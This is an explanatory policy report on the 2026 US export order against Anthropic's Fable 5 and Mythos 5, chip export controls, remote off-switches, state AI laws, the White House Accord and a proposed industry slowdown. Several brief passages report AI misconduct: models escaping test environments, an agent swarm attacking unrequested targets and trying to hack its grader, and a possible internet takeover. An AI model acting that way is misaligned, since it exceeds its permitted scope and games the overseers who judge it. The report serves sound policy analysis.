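The government's defenders describe the order as a last resort. According to David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, a trusted partner showed officials how to bypass the safeguards, and officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks says they turned to export controls only when Anthropic refused. Politico also reported, according to Bove, that Amodei resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* relays a claim from anonymous sources that officials feared a group linked to China might exploit the weakness.

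On this view, the order worked as it should. A company about to sell shares to the public has an incentive to play down a flaw in its newest product, and a regulator that had to hold hearings first might act too late. Anthropic had said a week before the launch that its safeguards were not ready. When Fable 5 returned, it had a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also flags harmless programming requests more often.

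Critics saw the export order as punishment of a company the government disliked. In February, during a dispute over military uses of Anthropic's models, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon had moved to blacklist it as a "supply chain risk". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) later called the government's record for those measures "slim". The court was not considering the export order, but its remark makes it harder to give the government the benefit of the doubt. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities.

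The evidence that Fable 5 posed an unusual danger is weak. In its own tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could reproduce the results in the Amazon report. If that is right, cutting off foreigners did almost nothing to keep the ability from China. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's own testing centre judged both the old and the new safeguards to be extraordinarily strong.

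However, hostility to Anthropic does not explain everything. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that in late June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. This suggests that officials worried about hacking abilities in general. But OpenAI received a request before release, while Anthropic received an order three days after release.

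Commerce published neither its evidence nor a standard that would apply to other companies, so outsiders cannot tell how much each motive counted. Without a published test to pass, Anthropic had to satisfy the officials who had written the letter, and it offered them much more than a repair. It promised government testers expanded early access to new models and a significant amount of computing capacity for their research. Some of this built on cooperation that began almost two years earlier, and may be good for safety, but Anthropic agreed to it while the government was keeping the company's best product off the market. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path that a presidential order had set out on June 2.

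Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe models. On June 10, two days before the letter, Amodei called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, according to Hendrix's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026). Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block a model that this testing found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic again supported a power to block unsafe releases, under a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said the order did not meet that description.

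*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks has accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to get regulation that suits it. A large company could indeed afford compulsory testing more easily than a small rival could. But a statute would also have restricted Anthropic, which kept asking for one after its models had returned. Some who share its wish for oversight disliked the use of export control to impose it. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a commentator who had backed earlier proposals called export control the government's "fastest and least answerable instrument".

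### What the shutdown changed abroad

The order cut off allies along with adversaries. The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, received an offer in early June, and lost it days later. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to both models while evaluating them. Even parts of the US National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

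Some members of Glasswing kept access to the older Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reports that the order did not appear to settle which members could keep it, so Anthropic decided case by case. American security firms kept access, but a European agency did not. The order therefore reduced Anthropic's power over its newest models while giving it more discretion over an older one.

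The British government lobbied Washington for an exemption without success. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites one source who put the odds at "zero chance". It also relays a report that officials had wanted to make Anthropic withdraw the models and had not been targeting Britain or Europe. The legal scholar Théodore Christakis takes a similar view in *The Anthropic episode* (2026), arguing that the order may have been a legitimate security measure or a misguided one, but was not a deliberate "kill switch" against allies. That is probably correct, though it offers limited comfort, because nearly all the comparable models Europeans could still use in June were also American, and the US could apply the same legal theory to them. France's Mistral, the nearest European substitute, lagged behind them.

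Governments mostly responded with statements and plans. The European Commission said that such measures must "not be discriminatory", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Within three days, the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government, published proposals for reducing dependence in *Dependence Day?* (2026). India went somewhat further and began work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure, according to Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* (2026). At the G7 summit, leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. The scheme might make access more predictable for its members, but would leave them just as dependent on American suppliers.

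The European Commission published the EU's largest programme, the Technological Sovereignty Package, on June 3, nine days before the US order, so it was not a response to the shutdown. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the package aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, as part of about €422 billion of investment in technology over a decade. The Commission had not confirmed where the money would come from. Some European researchers wanted massive joint investment, while others thought that Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

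There is even less evidence about businesses. Digital Today's *Anthropic model access block fallout* cites a CNBC report that companies were reconsidering their reliance on closed models and looking at open ones they could run themselves. Greenberg Traurig advised clients to find every system that might call the two models and every foreign employee who might use those systems. Spencer Fane recommended contracts that provide for a sudden shutdown ordered by the government and require suppliers to show that a substitute is ready. The advice is sensible, but it does not show how many companies acted on it.

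European agencies still got access slowly after the controls ended. Press reports in June had listed the EU's cybersecurity agency among the organisations with access to Mythos, but it began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which the agency could not yet use. Anthropic had not let the UK's AI Security Institute test that model before its release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, although OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra in advance.

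## Controls on AI chips, from export licences to remote shut-off

The US government could take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June because both models ran on Anthropic's own servers. An AI chip usually ends up in someone else's building, where it keeps working even if its maker or a government later wants it shut off. Since October 2022 the United States has therefore restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China. Members of Congress now want to track chips after the sale, and some researchers have designed chips that would stop working without continued permission. Each step gives the authorities more control over smuggled chips, but also over chips that customers bought legally.

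### Why chips make a good control lever

Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling the computing power, or "compute", that it needs. The usual starting point is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues. Building a model takes data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy without limit once it leaks. Compute is easier to govern because regulators can detect it, count it and deny people access to it, and because few firms make the chips that provide it.

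Large training runs are hard to hide. In 2025 the largest drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025). Sellers can refuse to supply chips, and a chip in use in one data centre cannot be used in another at the same time. Regulators can also count chips and add up their performance. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines TSMC needs to make them.

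Compute can be counted, so officials have also used it as a measure of danger. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, singled out models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and California's frontier AI law uses the same figure. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second at best. If a developer gets 40% of that speed in practice, 30,000 of these chips need a little over three months to reach 10^26. The threshold appealed to regulators because nobody reaches it by accident or without a large amount of hardware.

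### Export licences

A seller applies to the Commerce Department for an export licence to ship chips abroad. A refusal blocks the shipment but does not affect chips that have already arrived, so Commerce cannot use licensing to switch off a foreign hospital's computers. Licensing also creates no shut-off key for criminals to steal. They have to smuggle chips instead, typically by naming a false customer or sending them through a country that may receive them.

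Chinese companies used restricted chips without importing them by renting time on chips in other countries. The Commerce Department responded with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to ship the chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

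The threshold for "significant" is a combined total processing performance of 12 million, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200, the strongest Nvidia chip that Washington has lately allowed into China, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Those chips would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, but less than six weeks to perform 10^24. The rule therefore restricts fairly modest training runs as well as the largest. It also counts linked data centres together, so a Chinese customer cannot avoid the limit just by spreading its work over several sites.

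The new rule attaches the condition to the chip, which avoids the old question of whether remote use is an export. A data centre in Malaysia may need US permission to take on a large Chinese customer even if it had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though many buyers with US headquarters are exempt. The Commerce Department has already put the rule into force and is taking public comments until January 19, 2027.

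John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule in a statement that described the most advanced chips as "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*). In December 2025, however, the Trump administration authorised exports of the H200, a very good chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that documents show the administration has approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies, while federal investigators look into whether other chips were unlawfully rerouted.

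A power that Congress granted for national security had become a source of income and a bargaining tool. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) attributes this to a failure to define the harm. Because no administration had specified what "AI weaponization" meant, nobody had to show that it had become less likely before relaxing the rule. That explains how the reversal was possible, but a clear definition would hardly have stopped a president determined to make a deal.

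Congress is trying to take back some of the discretion. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It is one of three chip bills that House and Senate leaders agreed to add to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on December 3 (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). None of the three bills had become law by December 5.

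### Location verification

Another of the three bills, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to show where their chips are. The least intrusive ways to do this are inspections and signed statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for. The most demanding is a "ping", in which a trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message. The chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the reply takes.

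The method works because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur and the landmark is in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away, a reply can come back in a few milliseconds, since light in optical fibre covers roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the round trip takes at least 26 milliseconds by fibre, and at least 17 even at the full speed of light. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

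A chip that fails the location test keeps running, but the exporter may have to report the failure, and the Commerce Department can then investigate or refuse the customer's next order. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could have another machine in Kuala Lumpur answer for it, but would have to extract a separate key from every smuggled chip.

The greater danger is in the information collected. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version of the bill that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June, would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of each exported AI chip. That record would show the U.S. government, and any spy who copied it, where the computing capacity of every country that buys American chips is located, including the data centres of its armed forces.

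The text says it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or "geofencing", which disables a chip outside a permitted area, but it does not forbid Commerce from requiring them. Commerce keeps all its other export powers, and within two years of the law taking effect it would have to begin assessing stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use". It could then make those mechanisms compulsory. Congress would get regular reports and 30 days' notice of any waiver, but the text carries over a provision of the 2018 export control law that exempts the department's decisions from most of the usual rules on court review.

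Supporters of stricter controls think the bill has become too weak. The original text (U.S. Congress, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) for a version that allows a year and accepts inspections instead. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that these inspections need only be "periodic", so a smuggler who knows the date can put the chips back in time. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the objection is sound. Nuclear inspectors deal with the same problem by arriving at short notice.

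The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Nvidia's representatives told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. Foster says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia already sells Fleet Intelligence, software that customers use to monitor their own chips and that could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

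### Licences that run out

A register of smuggled chips does not stop anyone using them, but offline licensing would. James Petrie describes one design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing* (2024). A regulator signs a digital licence that allows a particular chip a limited amount of use. The owner loads the licence onto the chip, which checks the signature and runs until the allowance is used up, then stops unless it gets a new licence. The chip does not need an internet connection for this, so a smuggler cannot avoid the limit by keeping it offline.

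Petrie thought existing chips might support this within a year through an update to their firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls the hardware. Public documents suggested that the H100 already had the necessary security features. Without hardware changes, an attacker with the right equipment could still tamper with a chip, but doing so reliably to thousands would be expensive.

This design gives regulators a great deal of power because they can use it by doing nothing. To block an exporter's next shipment, a government has to refuse a request, but it could stop chips already running a country's banks or hospitals by leaving renewals unanswered. The chips would also stop if the licensing office went bankrupt, suffered a cyberattack or closed during a budget dispute. A one-week licence would let the regulator halt a dangerous training run quickly, but customers would never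 be more than a week from losing their machines. A one-year licence would give customers time to find another supplier, but it would also give a smuggler time to finish training.

Someone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue licences for smuggled chips and defeat the control entirely, at least until the regulator replaced the matching key inside every chip. But they could not use the key to stop other people's chips, because a licence only gives permission.

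### Remote off-switches

With a remote off-switch, by contrast, the chip runs without prior permission until it receives a signed command to stop, so most customers would never notice the switch. It is also easier to evade than an expiring licence, because an owner who expects a command can disconnect the chip from the network. Smugglers and hostile armies would do so at once, but an ordinary cloud company could not, because it has to stay online to serve its customers. The key to an off-switch is also far more useful to an attacker, who could steal it and shut down lawful users' chips, perhaps all on the same day.

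Nvidia's main argument against remote shut-off is that hackers could exploit it. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (August 2025), its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that such controls would also undermine trust in American technology. He compared them to the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the early 1990s to encrypt telephone calls while letting the government listen in. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access. Few people bought the phones, and the government abandoned the scheme.

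Reber's argument is strong against a secret or permanent shut-off switch controlled by one key. It has less force against inspections or pings, where a stolen key could not shut down any chips. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since it wants to sell to customers abroad who would rather not depend on Washington's goodwill.

China reacted before any such switch existed. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip made to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited the American proposals to track chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such backdoor, and Reber's article followed five days later. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told China's largest technology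 companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for their market. Beijing may have believed the accusation or used it to help Huawei, its leading chipmaker. Either way, the proposals alone gave China a reason to replace the chips they would have covered. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes China's response when the Senate moved in July 2026 to put the three chip bills into the defence bill.

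Some people who fear misaligned AI want a shut-off that covers far more than one country's exports. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes an international "Off Switch" that would give governments the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier AI everywhere. Control of specialised chips would be a large part of it. The paper was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of lost control, misuse and war as low under this plan, but they rate the risk of harmful lock-in, such as a stable global dictatorship, as medium, the same as under today's light regulation. They rate lock-in risk as high if the United States races to gain control of AI alone, which is a good reason to ask whether several parties could control the switch jointly.

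### Splitting the keys among several parties

Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple (2025) propose hardware for enforcing rules on AI chips in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. A second processor would sit beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. It would check each job against agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run, and could prove compliance without revealing the model. The designs would be public so that a buyer or a rival government could look for hidden functions. The rules could be updated as AI changes. Whoever can change the rules can add a shut-off, so it matters who may sign an update. One option is to give several parties a key each and require a minimum number of signatures.

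Suppose the United States, China, the European Union, India and an international agency each hold one key to an off-switch, and any three keys can trigger it. Suppose also that each key has an independent 10% chance over some period of reaching someone who would abuse it. If the switch had only a single key, the chance of abuse would be 10%. Requiring three of five keys lowers it to 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or about 0.9%.

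Splitting the keys could also make a justified shutdown more likely. If each holder has an 80% chance of agreeing to one, at least three of the five will agree about 94% of the time. That chance falls if the dangerous training run belongs to one of the holders. If that holder and a close ally both refuse, the other three must all agree, and the chance drops to 51%.

The gain in security depends on the holders being independent. If all five store their keys in the same kind of device, and there is a 5% chance that someone finds a flaw in it, the chance of abuse rises from 0.9% to almost 6%. Three keys held by three ministries of one government offer little protection against that government. The Clipper scheme also split its keys between two US agencies, but this did not reassure people who distrusted the United States.

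The number of signatures has opposite effects on the two kinds of chip:

| Signatures required | Holders who can stop the chips with an off-switch | Holders who can stop the chips by refusing to renew a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |

A cautious negotiator might ask for signatures from four of five keyholders instead of three. This would make an off-switch harder to abuse, but if chips need renewed licences to keep running, any two keyholders could stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Losing two keys in a fire would have the same effect.

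Chips also accept firmware updates signed by their maker. If only Nvidia can sign them, then Nvidia, or any government able to give it orders, can replace the software that counts the signatures. The five parties would therefore also have to share the update-signing key, and each would need some assurance that the factory had built the chip to the published design. The United States would have to give up a power it now holds alone, and no American measure in force or before Congress provides for that.

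### How long the chokepoint will last

All these designs depend on buyers having no other source of chips. In late 2026 China still did not have enough good chips of its own. Epoch AI estimated in November, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

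The gap matters less for running models than for training them. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported. The work of serving many customers is easy to divide among weaker chips, so this does not show that DeepSeek could train its next model on them. But a country that can run good models on domestic chips is much less exposed to a foreign off-switch, even if it still wants American chips for training.

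Developers are also getting more out of each chip. On December 4 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A rule covering only models trained with at least 10^26 operations would have missed them. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that algorithms improve by about 400% a year. If that means a fivefold gain, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train one year would take 2 × 10^25 the next and 4 × 10^24 the year after. Ball adds that a fixed threshold also becomes too broad, because it eventually covers small firms whose models are no longer remarkable.

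This is a stronger argument against the threshold than against controlling chips. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since finding better algorithms takes many experiments. Export licensing limits how many experiments a rival can run, whatever the size of its final training run.

Spreading a training run over many sites makes it harder to detect. Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one company links several data centres, from decentralised training, in which volunteers or small firms pool chips over the internet without a central operator. Companies had already used several data centres for models such as GPT-4.5. Newer methods let the sites exchange data up to 500 times less often. One decentralised project, INTELLECT-1, trained a model of about 10 billion parameters with chips on different continents, synchronising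 them once every 38 minutes. Without such an operator, authorities would also have nobody to order to stop the training.

Those decentralised models did worse on tests than conventionally trained models of similar size. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to keep their lead, since these companies have far more chips and can adopt any useful method themselves. They therefore think export controls will stay relevant for the foreseeable future. They are more worried about "compute structuring", in which a developer splits one run among several cloud providers so that each piece looks harmless. The November rule's treatment of linked data centres addresses this only if someone can see the links. That would require cloud providers to share information about their customers, which would create another record of who is computing what.

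Some dangerous uses of AI need so little compute that chip controls won't prevent them. Gupta and Reddie point out that Ukraine's armed forces run small AI models on Nvidia devices roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. They conclude that controls on large-scale compute mostly burden those who pose no particular threat, such as small laboratories and poorer countries that end up renting AI from foreign companies. This is overstated for the models that worry governments most, since a system like Mythos still takes many chips to build and to run at scale. But chip controls will increasingly work best on people who follow the rules and buy American chips. Countries that switch to Huawei would escape US licences, but China could then introduce its own.

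## Licences, pre-release review and agreed slowdowns

Chip controls affect AI developers indirectly, by limiting the hardware they can get. Governments can also regulate the models themselves, and companies can agree with one another to hold models back.

Under a licence, a developer may not release a model until an official body approves it. American regulators already require such approval for new medicines and airliners. In a pre-release review, officials or outside experts examine the model before the public gets it, but they cannot block its release, and the developer decides what to do about their findings. In an agreed slowdown, rival companies promise one another to train or release models more slowly. Together they can withhold a better model that one of them might otherwise have sold.

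No American law requires a licence to release a frontier model, but for 18 days in June the Commerce Department required an export licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had much the same effect. Two days before that order, Amodei had proposed compulsory testing in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Such testing would also work as a licence, much as it does for aircraft.

### What the June 2 order requires

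President Trump signed the main federal measure on pre-release review, an executive order called *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order encourages developers to give the government and "trusted partners" early access to their models but does not require it. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

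The compulsory parts of the executive order apply to federal agencies. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that agencies must speed up their use of AI for cybersecurity, design a voluntary framework for working with developers before release, and prioritise prosecuting AI-enabled cyberattacks. The order gave agencies including the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA) a 60-day deadline, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026).

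The executive order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before release. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), which compares the signed order with an earlier draft, counts those days back from the release to other trusted partners, while news reports counted back from the wider release. The draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, cites reports that he did so after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. If those reports are right, the industry facing review helped to shorten it.

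A voluntary review can still be hard to refuse. In *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the law firm Taft says that taking part may become an industry norm. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department gave companies a stronger reason to take part when it used export controls against Anthropic. If officials back a review with an unrelated power, the review starts to work like a licence, but without the published criteria and right of appeal that a licensing law would normally contain.

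Early access is also valuable in itself, because for up to a month the government may have a model that can find software flaws nobody else knows about. The NSA can use the same flaw to protect American networks or to spy on foreign ones. It is reasonable to want American agencies to learn of a dangerous ability before hostile ones do. But the scheme uses classified benchmarks, so outsiders will struggle to judge whether officials are choosing the right models.

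### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

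The companies also promised to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models being tested reached systems outside the test.

The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. On December 3 the White House told the six companies to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for internal controls that the auditors would audit against are due a month later, by January 31, 2027.

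An auditor who finds a serious failure can report it to the board committee but cannot stop a release. The Accord gives no outside body the power to stop one either. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but did not say who would sit on it.

### Three state laws

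Companies cannot opt out of the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed, but none of the three requires them to get permission before releasing a model.

| State | In force from | Main duties of large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York (RAISE Act) | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
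| Illinois (SB 315) | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and California uses the same figure for its strictest duties. Illinois also aims its audits at large developers and is the first state to require them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

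These laws barely raise the control dilemma. They let a state fine a company that fails to publish or report, but not keep a model from a hospital or a rival. This also limits the protection they offer. A company could publish a weak safety framework, follow it fully and still release a dangerous model. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered. The laws' effect depends mostly on what journalists, investors and courts do with the information, and companies may black out sensitive passages.

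### Rules that suit the companies they bind

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Expensive rules are one way this can happen. In an invented example, if a licence cost $10 million a year in testing and paperwork, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on the licence, while a start-up with $50 million in revenue would spend 20%. The large company might welcome such a rule even if it did nothing for safety.

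The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to letting the makers of new medicines design an approval process so expensive that no generic version can reach the market. Rules that hold back generics can change, however. Until 1984, American companies often had to repeat costly clinical trials to sell a copy of a newer drug. That year, Congress let them rely on the original trials and show only that the copy acted the same way in the body. Generics have since grown from about a fifth of American prescriptions to about nine in ten.

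The other route is expertise, because a regulator needs people who understand frontier models and the companies can pay them far more. Karpf (2026) makes this point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* about evaluators who would work inside Anthropic. An evaluator who earns a fifth of what the people at the next desk earn will eventually apply for a job at the company. If the company's funders pay the evaluators a competitive salary instead, the evaluators are hardly independent.

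Karpf draws a comparison with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Karpf also cites another critic's complaint that Anthropic can take away any authority that METR, the nonprofit evaluator Amodei names, has over it.

Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but thinks his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic. The suspicion of influence extends to the White House. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the Accord, had given $25 million with his wife in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation does not prove a bargain, but Trump is the closest thing the Accord has to an outside enforcer.

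Defenders of regulation have several replies, and the simplest is to exempt companies below a revenue threshold. According to an article in Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly insisted that rules should spare small companies that are not at the frontier. With a $500 million threshold, the start-up in the example would pay nothing, and a company just above the threshold would pay 2% of its revenue.

That answers most of the cost objection to laws like New York's. It helps a challenger less, because the challenger starts paying these costs just as it becomes big enough to threaten the leaders. A revenue threshold may also miss a small laboratory with a dangerous model. California adds a computing threshold, but most of this year's Claude models fell below it.

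Another reply is to write the criteria into law. If a statute lists the tests a model must pass, sets a deadline for the decision and requires written reasons, an official has less room to favour a friend. However, the Accord gives much of the work of writing the tests to the companies, which agreed to meet regularly to establish standards.

Independent auditors could supply the missing expertise, but only if the companies do not control them. In 2002, after Enron, Congress created a board to inspect auditing firms and barred those firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit. A similar system for AI could charge developers a fee and let a public body choose the auditors. Under the Accord, each company hires its own.

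The risk of regulatory capture is a weak reason to reject disclosure laws, because they cost large companies little and exempt most small ones. It is a much stronger reason to worry about licences, because a licensing body that depends on the leading companies for its knowledge might approve their models quickly and keep their rivals waiting.

### The autumn slowdown

Around September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that testing alone was no longer enough and that companies should improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading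 their performance. Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic made a firm promise only on the first step. It offered evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they found, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026).

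OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within a day that the industry needed to pace itself and promised the same access. Musk posted "Dario is right". Three days later Altman said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down*). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development.

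Agreeing on how to slow down was harder. According to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals that the industry had discussed, but the company would probably struggle to get every frontier developer to accept one. On November 30 the two companies published separate plans. Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which companies would raise only as safeguards proved effective. They did not say who would enforce the limits. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. Rivals could not have relied on this pause, because outsiders learned of it only two months later.

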